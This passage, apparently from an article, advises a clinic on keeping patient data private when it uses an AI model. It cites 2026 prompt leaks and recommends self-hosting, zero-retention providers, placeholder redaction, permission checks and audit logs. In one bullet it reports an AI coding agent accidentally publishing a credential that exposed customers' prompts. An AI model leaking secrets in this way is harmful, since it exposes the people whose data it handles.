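- Together AI had stored samples of customers' prompts for testing. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that an AI coding agent accidentally published a credential for the collection and that an outsider downloaded it.
- An intruder got into a server at NEAR AI through a flaw in widely used software for running models. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in the company's "confidential mode".
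- Fireworks AI disclosed a second incident, which exposed customer data and some conversations with the AI assistant in Notion, a note-taking program, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*.

A provider's staff or contractors may also read prompts. Drawing on leaked documents, Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of the prompts contained sensitive personal information.

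The clinic's safest option is to run the model itself. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, and staff would have to maintain it and accept a weaker model. Dragos thinks self-hosting makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work, but patients' letters would surely qualify. The next best option is to contract directly with the company that runs the model, rather than through an aggregator or reseller. If the clinic uses OpenRouter, it can restrict its requests to endpoints with zero retention and exclude providers that may store data. Turning off training doesn't by itself exclude providers that keep prompts.

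The clinic should replace identifiers with labels and send only the fields that the question needs, whichever provider it chooses. A thief who copied Lund's prompt from the rebuilt assistant would learn that someone started bisoprolol 12 days ago and is sleeping badly, whereas the old prompt contained his name and phone number, the full story of Ms Halvorsen's treatment, and two other patients' messages.

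### When the name has to stay

Some questions are about a particular person. Suppose the duty doctor asks, "What dose did the psychiatrist prescribe for Ines Halvorsen?" If the software had removed her name from everything, the assistant could not answer, or might find another patient's dose.

Even here, the model may not need the name. Software on the clinic's computers can look it up in the patient register, check that the doctor is treating Ms Halvorsen, and search only her letters. It then sends the model the question and the relevant passage, with her name replaced by "[PERSON_1]" in both. When the answer comes back, the software restores her name and shows the doctor her birth date and the original letter beside the answer. The doctor can then check the dose against the letter instead of relying on the model's wording.

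In other cases, the question is about the identifier itself. The hospital may have sent one letter about Ines Halvorsen, born on 14 March 1979, and another about Inez Halvorson, born on 14 May 1979. If the doctor asks whether they are the same patient, labels would hide the differences in spelling and birth date that the assistant needs to answer. The assistant also needs the real identifiers to check that a referral has the right name and address, or to sort out a family history in which two brothers share an initial.

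For these tasks, the clinic should let the model see the identifiers instead of redacting them, because confusing two patients could be more dangerous than a leak. It should tighten the other controls and ideally run the model on its own computers. The permission check should admit only staff who are treating the patient, and the system should not save the exchange as a memory or reuse it as a demonstration.

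The clinic should also record who asked about whom. The permission check doesn't show whether the duty doctor is looking up her sister-in-law to treat her or out of curiosity, but an auditor can ask the doctor afterwards. The record needs only the doctor's name, the patient's number and the time, so the clinic can keep it long after deleting the prompt and the answer.
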